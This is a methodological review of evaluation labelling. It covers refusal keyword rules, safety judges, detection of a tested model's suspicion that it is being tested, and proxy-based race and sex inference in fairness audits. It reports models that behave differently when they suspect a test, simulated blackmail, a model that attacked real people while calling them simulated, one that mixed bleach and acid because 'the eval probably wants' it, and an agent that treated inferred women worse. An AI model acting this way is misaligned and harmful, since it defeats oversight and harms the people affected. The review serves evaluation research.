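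Several studies have checked keyword rules by hand. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias by nationality, a keyword rule flagged 67 responses, of which 63 were real refusals. All four mistakes were on prompts about North Koreans, where the refusal phrase appeared in the middle of a substantive answer. All 63 real refusals came from Llama 3.1. The rule flagged only one response each from Gemma 3 and Mistral, and neither was a refusal. The overall precision of 94% therefore does not indicate how well the rule works on those two models.

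Adding a language model to keyword matching doesn't necessarily prevent false refusal labels. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used keywords followed by a small model, and later estimated that 36.5% of the about 219,000 responses it had labeled as refusals were not refusals. Correcting these labels left the main result roughly unchanged or slightly stronger for 24 of the 26 models tested, so the errors mainly distorted the results for the other two.

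Keyword rules work fairly well on some datasets. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that keywords matched the human consensus on 90% of responses to XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. A trained classifier matched it on 96.3%. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports an average recall of 98.5% on 504 responses balanced across models and topics.

That last figure is probably too high for the full data, because the rule had flagged half of the sampled responses. The reviewers found two or three missed refusals among the 252 unflagged responses, or about 1%. If the rule flags only 5% of all responses, missed refusals would make up about 1% of the full data, and recall would be around 80%.

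### A rubric for each prompt

Trained safety classifiers can also be much less reliable in some categories than in others. On C-SafeQA's untransformed queries, the PolyGuard classifier's labels differed from the reference labels on 32.1% of responses about unethical content and 94.6% of those about violence and terrorism. A developer who relied on PolyGuard could therefore work on fixing the wrong category.

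In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the judge more specific instructions. For every prompt in their DiagSafe benchmark, a language model writes a rubric listing the harms a response might cause, along with exceptions such as factual discussion or an explicit refusal. A tactful refusal and a blunt one should then get the same verdict, because neither contains a listed harm.

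In a test on 236 human-labelled responses, the best judge matched the human labels 95.3% of the time with rubrics and 87.3% with only a general safety prompt. Two other judges also improved with rubrics, to about 90%. Trained classifiers scored between 69% and 87%. Agreement between judges rose from kappas of 0.56–0.77 with the general prompt to 0.83–0.86 with rubrics.

The best judge, Hy3, had also written the rubrics, which may have given it an advantage. Any mistakes in the rubrics would also affect all the judges, although experts approved 251 of the 252 rubrics they reviewed. DiagSafe has 84 detailed harm labels, so the 236 responses average fewer than three per label. This is enough to show that rubrics improve verdicts overall, but not that verdicts are equally accurate in every category.

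Li and colleagues used the rubrics to compare three models with overall unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave unsafe responses to 20.1% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, compared with 13.0% for Kimi-K2.6. The largest difference was in the narrower category of radiological and nuclear risks, where the rates ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%.

That 14-point difference could be due to chance, though a nuclear safety team might take it very seriously. DiagSafe has 34 categories at this level, with an average of about 100 prompts each. Comparing three models in pairs across all of them gives 102 comparisons. If the models were equally safe and their results independent, at least one difference this large relative to its sampling error would be quite likely. Because the models answered the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt would be a better test, and testing them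 on new prompts in that category would be better still.

### One model for category and verdict

If one language model assigns both the harm category and the verdict, its errors on one may be related to its errors on the other. For instance, a model that mistook a harmless chemistry lesson for weapons advice would wrongly put the prompt in the weapons category and count the response as a failure there.

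Some evidence suggests that such a judge can err in the same direction on several labels. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of requests to get around unfair rules, one model assigned several labels to each response. It matched two human reviewers closely on whether the response helped, deflected or refused (kappas of 0.89 and 0.93). But it marked harm and engagement with the user's argument more often than they did, and agreement on both labels was lower (kappas of about 0.5 to 0.6). These figures cover each label separately, so they don't show whether the errors occurred on the same responses.

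A second automated judge may make different mistakes from the first. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three automated judges agreed with one another at kappas between 0.47 and 0.66, and each was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm, so changing the judge could change which category looks worst. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, found that GPT-4o's agreement with people ranged from a kappa of 0.56 on ambiguous prompts to 0.71 on harmful instructions.

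Models from different developers can give very similar labels. *Aegis2.0* (2025) reports that safety labels from NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 correlated strongly with those from two Mistral models. This is weak evidence of shared errors, because accurate labels would correlate too. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used one judge from the Llama family and one from Qwen to assess 21 models. The judges gave similar results for unnecessary refusals but differed substantially on harmful compliance.

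None of these studies measures how often a wrong category and a wrong verdict occur on the same exchange. Researchers could measure this by having people assign both labels to a random sample of exchanges, then comparing how often the model's verdict is wrong when its category is correct and when its category is incorrect.

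## Sorting transcripts by whether the model suspects a test

Safety evaluators can use a language model to label each transcript by whether the tested model said it suspected a test, then compare how often the tested model misbehaved in the two groups. If a model behaves well mainly when it suspects a test, its good results are poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

An early example is Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which put models in simulated companies where they could take harmful actions such as blackmail. In one experiment, Claude's instructions were to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test.

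With the newest models, the comparison group, made up of transcripts in which the model doesn't suspect a test, has almost disappeared. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In a set of 500 transcripts, that would leave 20 for the comparison group. If the labeller missed 5% of the other 480, it would wrongly add 24 transcripts to those 20, and the model would have suspected a test in most of the comparison group.

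The 96% is the share of transcripts in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. Anthropic used a stricter definition for the 43% it reported, so the two figures don't conflict.

### Kinds of suspicion

The same labeller can produce very different slices from two reasonable definitions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* has separate labels for recognising a test-like question and for inferring that the user means to test the model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning showed the first in 43% of transcripts and the second in 2.5%. On HarmBench, the figures were 0.5% and 14%. A reader who wants to know whether the model suspected a trap would get the wrong slice from the first label, even if the labeller applied it perfectly.

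The kind of suspicion also matters for behaviour. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they drew the most suspicion. A language model then labelled what the tested model thought the user was testing:

| Suspicion in the reasoning | Transcripts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,889 | 35% |
| Test of what the model can do | 2,863 | 43% |
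| Test of what the model is willing to do | 3,008 | 80% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54% |
| Test of something unspecified | 1,103 | 77% |

Combining the last four rows gives a "suspicious" slice with a refusal rate of 62%, which describes none of them well. A new version of the model could change that figure a lot just by suspecting ability tests more often and safety tests less often.

Some disagreements come from the scoring instructions rather than from competing definitions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had GPT-5.4 score 30,000 outputs twice for awareness of being tested. One set of instructions used a scale from 0 to 3, defined every score and asked for the lower score when in doubt. The other used a scale from 0 to 100 and defined only the two ends. For post-trained Olmo 3 models, GPT-5.4 found some awareness in roughly 3% to 6% of outputs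 with the first set and in 57% to 67% with the second. Kappa between the two sets of scores was never above 0.09.

Heidari and colleagues then read 80 outputs that had scored 0 on the short scale and at least 75 on the long one. Only four explicitly mentioned a test. Most were about playing an assigned role, such as a supermarket manager whose boss wants to give customers a false reason for the store's closure. Labelling such role-play as evaluation awareness is an error under any sensible definition.

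The stricter instructions also produced a questionable label, a score of 1 for an output in which the model, playing a spokesperson, thought a reporter was probably "testing my confidence". Suspicion within the story doesn't show that the model suspected an evaluation. Heidari and colleagues didn't check either set of labels against independent human labels, so the error rate of the stricter version is unknown.

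### SayDo's three labellings

The most useful relabelling test comes from a robotics benchmark. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. For example, a laboratory robot is told to combine two bottles that turn out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Each task came in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm.

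Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled suspicion from the tested model's reasoning, without seeing the prompt or the outcome. This makes it less likely that one misreading will spoil both the label and the verdict, and in the closed-loop settings the verdicts came from the simulator's state. After a keyword search showed that the instructions sometimes let tentative remarks such as "this could be a test" go unlabelled, Alt revised them and relabelled everything twice. These are the results for the 2,326 hazardous episodes (single runs of a task) that all three labellings covered:

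| Labeller | Instructions | Suspicious episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Original | 299 | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Revised to count tentative suspicion | 353 | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Revised | 365 | 15.7% |

The labellings agreed on 97% to 98% of episodes, with kappas between 0.85 and 0.92, above Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80. However, the largest slice has 22% more episodes than the smallest.

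As with other rare slices, most of the agreement comes from episodes that every labeller leaves out. Suppose Sonnet flagged all 299 episodes in the original slice plus 66 more. The two labellings would disagree on only 2.8% of the 2,326 episodes, and kappa would be 0.88, but the slice would grow by 22%.

They could also change the slice's score considerably. If the model acted unsafely in 25% of the original 299, the rate in the enlarged slice could be from about 20% to 39%, depending on how it acted in the other 66. Comparing the unsafe rates under each labelling would narrow that range, which agreement figures can't do.

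Most of the growth came from rewording the definition in the instructions, which added 54 episodes. Changing the labelling model added a net 12. Across all hazardous episodes, the new wording raised the number in which the tested model was labelled suspicious by 9% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from 255 to 278, and by 45% for Qwen3.8-27B, from 56 to 81. A comparison of how suspicious these two models are therefore depends on how the labeller treats a "maybe".

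The 2,326 episodes are not a random selection either. Sonnet returned no label for another 436 hazardous episodes with visible reasoning. Its provider's content filter, which reacts to dangerous content, caused nearly all of its missing labels. DeepSeek and Kimi K3, the two models that voiced suspicion most often, produced 282 of the 436 episodes. By the original labels, 22% of the missing episodes were suspicious, compared with 13% of the rest.

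### Fifty hand-checked transcripts

Agreement between models doesn't show that a person would apply the same label. For *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, published in November 2026, one of the researchers read 50 of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning traces and compared their own labels with GPT-5.6 Terra's. The sample deliberately included 35 traces that Terra had flagged for at least one kind of awareness and only 15 that it hadn't.

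| | Person: aware | Person: not aware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra: aware | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| Terra: not aware | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Choosing so many flagged traces is a sensible way to measure precision. If Terra flags 15% of traces, a random sample of 50 would contain only seven or eight flagged ones. This sample has 35, and the person agreed with 32 of them (91%). With so few traces, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%, assuming the 35 are typical of flagged traces. They came from five of the study's 16 sets of prompts, so precision could differ on the others.

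The sample provides much weaker evidence about recall. Terra missed none of the 32 traces that the person considered aware, but the person read only 15 traces that Terra had not flagged. If Terra flagged 150 of 1,000 traces with 91% precision and missed awareness in a tenth of the other 850, it would find about 137 aware traces and miss 85, giving a recall of 62%. A random sample of 15 unflagged traces would include none of those 85 about one time in five.

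The overall agreement of 94% doesn't apply to the full data either, because it depends on the proportion of traces that are flagged. If the rates in the table held across the full data and Terra flagged 15% of traces, agreement would be nearly 99%. The researchers say they designed the sample to examine the kinds of cases Terra flags, and it does that well.

In a similar check by Zhuang and Aranguri, a person read 40 transcripts without seeing the automated labels. The person found suspicion in 18 of the 20 transcripts that the labeller had marked as suspicious, and in none of the ten it had marked as clear. In the other ten, the labeller had decided that talk of evaluation was not suspicion of a test, for example because the tested model thought its job was to evaluate another system. The person found real suspicion in two of those. Ten clear transcripts are again too few to rule out a substantial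 number of misses.

### Suspicion that the model doesn't voice

All of these labels describe what a model writes, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* quotes AISI results for two Claude models. Opus 4.6 identified an evaluation more often than Opus 4.5 when asked after an interaction (45.5% vs. 12.5% of the time), but brought it up unprompted less often (2.3% vs. 11.0%).

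A model's answer to a later question doesn't establish that it had the thought at the time. Still, treating these figures as rates of belief and voiced belief shows how large the error could be. If readers take "voiced suspicion" to mean belief, transcripts where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so are misses. The earlier shrinkage formula then applies, as long as the model behaves the same in those transcripts as in the ones where it voiced its belief. Comparing the two slices would show 98% of the true gap for Opus 4.5 and 56% for Opus 4.6. The newer model would seem much less affected by its beliefs about testing, even though only the rates of belief and voiced belief had changed.

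Researchers have tried to detect suspicion that models don't voice by measuring their internal activity. Heidari and colleagues built probes, simple measurements of this activity, from pairs of prompts that mention either a real user or an evaluator. In all six models, the best probe distinguished benchmark prompts from real users' prompts fairly well. But across 1,000 benchmark prompts, the probe's score was at most weakly correlated with whether the model voiced awareness of being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in either direction, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random measurement.

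The correlation is weak partly because fewer than 7% of the outputs received any score above 0. If 5% of outputs were positive and each output were a separate data point, even a probe that ranked every positive output above all the others would reach a correlation of only about 0.38. The noisy labels would lower it further. So the result is good evidence that these probes can't stand in for a transcript label, but weaker evidence that internal recognition and voiced suspicion are unrelated. Several models did voice more awareness of being tested when the researchers pushed their activity in the probe's "evaluation" direction.

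Researchers built the model organism in the other paper's title to get a better reference label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a special symbol when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity. The best method had a median score of 0.72 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it scored close to chance on one of them. For now, evaluators can label voiced suspicion with moderate confidence but have no dependable way to label unvoiced suspicion.

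### Suspicion and behaviour

In SayDo, the three models with openly available weights all acted unsafely less often in episodes where they voiced suspicion. It would be natural to conclude that suspicion made them careful. The last column here, calculated from Alt's published counts, shows why that is premature:

| Model | Unsafe when suspicious | Unsafe otherwise | Gap | Gap expected from the settings alone |
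|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% | 39% | 15 points | 10 points |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 38% | 13 points | 8 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 63% | 5 points | 7 points |

DeepSeek voiced suspicion in 61% of episodes in the simplest chat setting, where it acted unsafely only 2% of the time. With the simulated arm, it voiced suspicion in 29% and acted unsafely in 80%. The suspicious slice therefore contains more chat episodes, and would look safer even if suspicion made no difference within any setting. That alone would produce about two thirds of DeepSeek's gap and more than the whole of Qwen's. (This adjustment could also hide a real effect, if chat made the models safer partly by making them suspicious.)

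Combining models adds another distortion. Together, these three acted unsafely in 29% of the episodes where they voiced suspicion and 48% of the others. This 19-point gap is larger than the gap for any single model, because Qwen was the least safe and seldom voiced suspicion.

Comparing runs of the same prompt in the same setting would remove these two problems, but others would remain. When the model happens to reason more carefully, it may be more likely both to notice that the scene is artificial and to notice the bleach. Suspicion and safe behaviour would then be correlated without either causing the other.

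A model's behaviour can also influence whether it suspects a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people outside the exercise. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Its remarks about simulation may have been excuses for an attack it was already inclined to make. An evaluator who discarded such transcripts because the model "knew it was a test" would lose evidence of misconduct.

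Suspicion also does not always make a model more cautious. In one SayDo episode, DeepSeek identified the task as a simulated evaluation, guessed that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and mixed bleach with acid.

To find out how suspicion affects a model's behavior, researchers have to add or remove it themselves. Zhuang and Aranguri took one unsuspicious transcript for each of 52 prompts, replaced a sentence of the reasoning with one such as "Wait, the user might be testing my ability to refuse", and had the model continue 50 times. Compliance rates differed by 22 percentage points between an inserted sentence about refusing and one about following complex instructions. The prompt and the earlier reasoning were the same, so the inserted sentence must have caused the difference.

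The direction of the effect is less clear, because the paper's results section reports that sentences about safety tests raised compliance, while its discussion says they led to more refusals. The main tests also compared one kind of suspicion with another or with a generic "the user is testing me", so they don't measure the effect of suspicion compared with no suspicion. Suspicion was harder to remove. When the researchers cut a transcript just before the suspicious sentence and let the model continue, it expressed the same kind of suspicion again 66% of the time.

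Other experiments of this type have produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models.

Evaluators could make a better comparison by choosing at random whether to insert a suspicious sentence or a neutral one of similar length at the same point. They could also randomise what the prompt tells the model about its situation. They would then compare all the transcripts from each version, whatever the model went on to write, because sorting them by whether the model voiced suspicion would bring back the original problem.

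The wording of such a prompt needs testing first. Telling the model organism that it was not in an evaluation cut its use of the symbol on TruthfulQA from 99.9% to 0.5%. Telling it that it was deployed cut the rate only to 97.9%, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. An experiment using the second wording would have found almost no change in behaviour because the prompt had hardly changed what the model believed.

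## Inferred race, sex and other personal attributes

A transcript usually gives a labeller some evidence of whether the tested model suspected a test, but it may contain nothing about the user's race or sex. An evaluator checking whether a system treats groups of people equally then has to ask users for this information, find a record of it or guess.

Guessing personal attributes is common because asking about them is often difficult or illegal. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but its rules generally bar them from collecting data on applicants' race, except for mortgages. Regulators checking other loans for discrimination have therefore inferred race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) reports that regulators used inferred race to support a $98 million fine against a major car-loan company. The case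 was controversial, partly because later studies found the method exaggerated racial gaps.

The practice has since spread. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes insurance rules in New York and draft rules in Colorado under which it could be used. Zhu and colleagues report that Meta and Twitter have used similar methods to check their own systems.

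### Race from surname and address

The standard method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname, taken from census tables, and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans, a resident with that surname has a 75% probability of being Black.

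The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true. Relatives often live near each other, and "Asian" covers people of Indian and Japanese descent, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. The census also undercounts minorities, and its tables omit rare surnames. Even so, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) found that the most probable race was correct for 76% to 80% of North Carolina voters, depending on how precisely their addresses were located.

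### A 40-point gap that measures 100

Chen and colleagues use a toy case to show how such labels can exaggerate a gap. A lender approves everyone in a rich area and no one in a poor one:

| | Group A | Group B | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area | 70 people | 30 people | 100% |
| Poor area | 30 people | 70 people | 0% |

For example, a lender might approve everyone in a rich area and no one in a poor area. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B live in the rich area, the true gap in approval rates is 40 points. An evaluator who knows only the addresses might label everyone in the rich area as group A and everyone in the poor area as group B. The measured approval rates would then be 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

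Both labels have a precision of 70%, so nondifferential errors would have shrunk the gap to 16 points. But the address determines both the label and the loan, so the evaluator has measured the gap between two neighbourhoods rather than two races. Every member of B who got a loan is mislabelled A, and every member of A who was refused one is mislabelled B.

### Hard assignment and weighting

Chen and colleagues analyse two ways of estimating a gap between racial groups from probabilities of race. Hard assignment gives each person a race if its probability exceeds a threshold, such as 80%, and leaves out anyone with no race above the threshold. Weighting splits each person between the groups, so someone with a 70% probability of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B.

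The table applies both methods to four lending policies in the same two areas, with a threshold of 50%. The first two policies come from Chen and colleagues, and the other two are further invented examples.

| Approval rates | True gap | Hard assignment | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area 100%, poor area 0%, regardless of race | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich area: A 70%, B 80%. Poor area: A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
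| Rich area: A 80%, B 70%. Poor area: A 30%, B 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| Both areas: A 60%, B 40% | 20 | 8 | 3 |

Weighting gets the toy case exactly right, but it almost misses the lender that ignores the area and discriminates purely by race. It treats neighbours as if they all had the same chance of a loan, whatever their race. In general, the error in a group's weighted approval rate is

− (average covariance between group membership and approval among people with the same proxies) / (group's share of the population)

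Weighting underestimates the gap if members of the advantaged group do better than their neighbours, and overestimates it if they do worse. It is unbiased if approval is unrelated to race among people with the same proxies.

Hard assignment has two sources of error. In terms of precision and recall, Chen and colleagues' formula simplifies to

error in a group's rate = (1 − precision) × (intruders' rate − found members' rate) − (1 − recall) × (missed members' rate − found members' rate)

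In the toy case, group A's found members and its intruders all got loans, so the first part is zero. Its missed members all live in the poor area and got no loans, so the second part adds 0.3 × 100 = 30 points to A's rate. The same calculation for group B lowers its rate by 30 points. The two parts can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the direction of the error is hard to predict without knowing people's true race.

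### The mortgage data

Researchers can test both methods on mortgage applications, because US lenders have to report applicants' race. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012. They inferred race only from the racial mix of each applicant's census tract, a small area used for census statistics, because the public records omit names.

Hard assignment estimated the white approval rate accurately but underestimated the Black and Hispanic rates, so it exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and the other two groups. The Black applicants it identifies mostly live in mainly Black tracts, where lenders approved Black applicants less often than elsewhere. Weighting understated the gaps, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

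Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. It also made the exaggeration worse, even though it kept only the most confident labels, because the people it kept live in the most segregated tracts, which are the least typical.

A low threshold isn't a reliable solution either. Chen and colleagues attribute its smaller error to two biases that happened to offset each other in these data. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who were less concentrated in particular tracts, hard assignment could give estimates that were too high or too low, and the weighted estimate was only slightly too low.

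### Voters, car insurance and small businesses

Full BISG, which adds surnames, can still produce large errors. In a sample of one million North Carolina voters, McCartan and colleagues compared inferred race with the race voters stated when they registered. By stated race, Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to be registered as Democrats. The estimated gap was 24.1 points with weighting and 32.5 points with hard assignment.

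Here, hard assignment understated the gap instead of exaggerating it, probably because Black and white neighbours often belong to different parties. That makes this case more like the lender that discriminates within both areas than the one that looks only at the address.

Car insurance is closer to the toy case. Xin and colleagues matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters with average monthly premiums for a standard driver, which varied only by postcode, age and sex. They used a version of BISG that includes first names and labelled each voter with the most probable race. About 81% of the labels were correct. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% were Black. The study's counts imply that only 65% of Black voters were labelled Black, and most of the others were labelled white.

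| Difference from white voters' premium | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | $2.66 | $3.55 | $2.04 |
| Inferred race, if errors were unrelated to price | $1.71 | $2.52 | $1.68 |
| Inferred race, actual premiums | $3.42 | $3.32 | $1.77 |

For the middle row, Xin and colleagues replaced each person's premium with the average for their true racial group. This kept the labelling errors but removed the link between those errors and price, and every gap shrank. With the actual premiums, the Black–white gap was twice as large as in the middle row and 29% above its true size. Even after adjustment for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the inferred gap was $2.27 and the true one $1.74.

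*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that BISG's errors made the measured racial gap in small-business loan approval 43% too small. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) gives the gap as 1.4 percentage points using BISG and 2.3 using race inferred from images. The image-based figure is probably a better estimate, but it also relies on inferred race.

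### Bounds on the error

An evaluator who doesn't know the true gap may still want to know how far off the measured gap could be. In the toy case, with 30% of the labels wrong in each group, Zhu and colleagues' limit for nondifferential errors would be 40 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 24 points, but the actual error is 60 points.

Their general bound accounts for this with a term for how much the proxy's error rates vary with the outcome. That term is multiplied by the average outcome rate rather than the true gap, so a proxy related to the outcome can produce a measured gap where none exists. Calculating the term requires the true attribute for at least some people, or further assumptions about the proxies.

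Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, examine what an evaluator can conclude without such assumptions. The lender approves 60% of A and 40% of B in both areas, but the evaluator sees only that it approved 54 of 100 people in the rich area and 46 of 100 in the poor one. If the approvals went to members of A wherever possible, the gap would be 68 points in A's favour. If they went to members of B wherever possible, it would be 52 points in B's favour. Any gap between these extremes also fits the data, and more applicants from the same two areas would not narrow the range.

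Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as the proxy. The ranges comparing one racial group with the rest all contained the true gap, but they also all contained zero. Better proxies can narrow the range. In a separate test on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data were informative enough to show that the dosing algorithm served Asian patients worse than others by one measure. With weak proxies, though, a precise estimate of a gap depends mostly on the assumptions behind it.

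### Using surnames and outcomes to reduce the error

McCartan and colleagues replace the assumption behind weighting with a more plausible one, that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. Suppose that in one neighbourhood, 80% of people with one surname are Black, and 44% of everyone with that surname get loans. For another surname, the figures are 20% and 56%. Under this assumption, the 60-point difference in the Black share explains the whole 12-point difference in approval, which implies that the approval rate is 20 points lower for Black people than for others.

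For the North Carolina voters, this method estimated the party gap at 48.5 points, removing about 80% of the error from weighting. Using more precise addresses reduced the error much less. The method fails if decision-makers react to the names, so it would not suit a test like OpenAI's, where the user's name may itself change the model's response.

Fisher and colleagues go further and drop the address, because where people live affects whether they get loans. This makes each guess about race less accurate but can make the estimated gap more accurate. In a partly simulated test based on 2023 Los Angeles mortgages, they combined surnames with estimates of the racial mix at each income level. The typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates fell from 10.6 percentage points with ordinary weighting to 2.2.

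Another approach uses the outcome to help infer race. If lenders refuse Black applicants more often, a refusal is some evidence that an applicant is Black. In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) trained a model on mortgage applications with known race, using the loan decision, income and loan amount as well as the address. On other applications from the same five states, the model estimated approval rates more accurately than BISG for all four racial groups studied. A similar method using party membership also outperformed BISG on North Carolina voters.

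This requires knowing the true race of some people from the setting being studied. A model trained on one lender's decisions learns how strongly race and refusal are linked at that lender. If the model is then used to infer race at a fairer lender, the estimated racial gap in refusals could reflect the first lender's decisions.

### Dialect, skin tone and inferred sex

Evaluations of language and image systems also raise the question of whether the system responds to the personal attribute or to the proxy. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of toxic-comment classifiers. Dialect may affect the classifier's performance most, while a legal audit may require information about race.

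The gap between dialects can differ widely from the gap between races. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of harmless posts in a certain dialect and 10% of other harmless posts, regardless of the author's race. If Black users write 40% of their harmless posts in that dialect and white users write 2% of theirs in it, the classifier flags 14% of Black users' harmless posts and 10.2% of white users'. An auditor who uses dialect as a stand-in for race would report a gap of 10 percentage points when the racial gap is 3.8. The 10-point figure is correct if the question is how the classifier treats the dialect. The toy lending case has the same structure, with neighbourhood in place of dialect.

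If an image system makes more errors on darker skin, expert ratings of skin tone in the photographs are a better reference for studying those errors than self-reported race, because people who identify as the same race can have very different skin tones. Self-reported race is the better reference for studying which racial groups the errors affect.

Zhu and colleagues measured gaps significantly more accurately when they corrected for the proxies' errors than when they used the proxies uncorrected. They tested the correction on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and on COMPAS, the reoffending data in which race guessed from surnames had hidden large gaps.

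Sometimes the AI system itself makes the inference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) examines a log in which an AI agent's reasoning shows whether it took an account holder to be male or female. The agent proposed action against 36.9% of the accounts it thought belonged to women and 31.2% of those it thought belonged to men. Among accounts with similar risk scores, the rate was still 6.0 percentage points higher on average for those it thought belonged to women.

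When an evaluation tests whether an agent treats people differently based on the sex it infers, the agent's guess is the right label even when it is wrong. If the agent mistakes a man for a woman and treats him worse because of it, it has still discriminated by sex. Comparing people by their true sex would understate this effect, because the agent treated some of the men as women. But only that comparison shows how women fare as a group, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing by both inferred and true sex.

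### Consent and the alternatives to guessing

Collecting people's true attributes would avoid most of these errors, but a lender that knows an applicant's race can use it to discriminate, which is why the law restricts collection. Customers may also distrust a company's reasons for asking, and leaked records of race or disability could do harm.

Inference doesn't avoid the privacy problem, because it assigns people a sensitive attribute without asking them, and more accurate guesses reveal more. Zhu and colleagues propose using deliberately weak proxies and correcting for their errors. Their method estimates how often each of three proxies is wrong from the pattern of agreement among them. On COMPAS, it worked with proxies as little as 68.85% accurate. But it needs proxies whose errors are independent once the true attribute is known, which is unlikely if two of them rely on the same address.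 People may also object to being labelled without consent, even if the label is unreliable.

Other replies concern how to collect the information safely. US lenders may already ask applicants to volunteer their race if the answer is used only to check compliance. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues suggest asking after the decision, when the answer can no longer affect it, or requiring collection for a limited purpose, as the Affordable Care Act does for federal health data. Xin and colleagues point to a UK government proposal for trusted intermediaries, which would hold the data and run the comparison without showing the company anyone's race.

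Asking applicants their race after the decision protects them from discrimination in that decision, but not from a later leak or misuse. Using an intermediary reduces those risks, but people have to trust it. Some people will also decline to answer voluntary questions, and they may have been treated differently from those who answer. These drawbacks are serious for a company that wants a record of every customer's race, but easier to manage for one that only wants to check its proxy, since it can ask a small random sample, follow up with those who don't reply and delete the answers afterwards.

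## Correcting subgroup results with a checked sample

An evaluator who has trusted labels for a random sample of items can use them to correct the subgroup score as well as to test the labeller. The simplest correction needs only the labeller's precision and NPV, but it relies on an assumption that often fails. Other methods avoid this assumption by making fuller use of the checked items.

### Reversing the mixture formula

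Suppose a model scores 60% on the items labelled as creative writing and 50% on the rest. Precision is 67% and NPV is 99.7%, much like Arena's creative-writing labels in 2024. If the errors are nondifferential, the earlier shrinkage formula also works backwards:

true gap = observed gap / (PPV + NPV − 1) = 10 / 0.667 = 15 points

true score outside the slice = 50 − (1 − 0.997) × 15 ≈ 50

true score in the slice = 50 + 15 = 65

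The precision is an estimate. If it comes from 100 checked items, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 76%, which puts the true gap between about 13 and 17 points. The two scores also have sampling errors, and dividing by 0.667 makes those errors 50% larger. With 1,000 items in the slice and 9,000 outside it, the 95% interval for the true gap, including both sources of error, is about 10 to 20 points.

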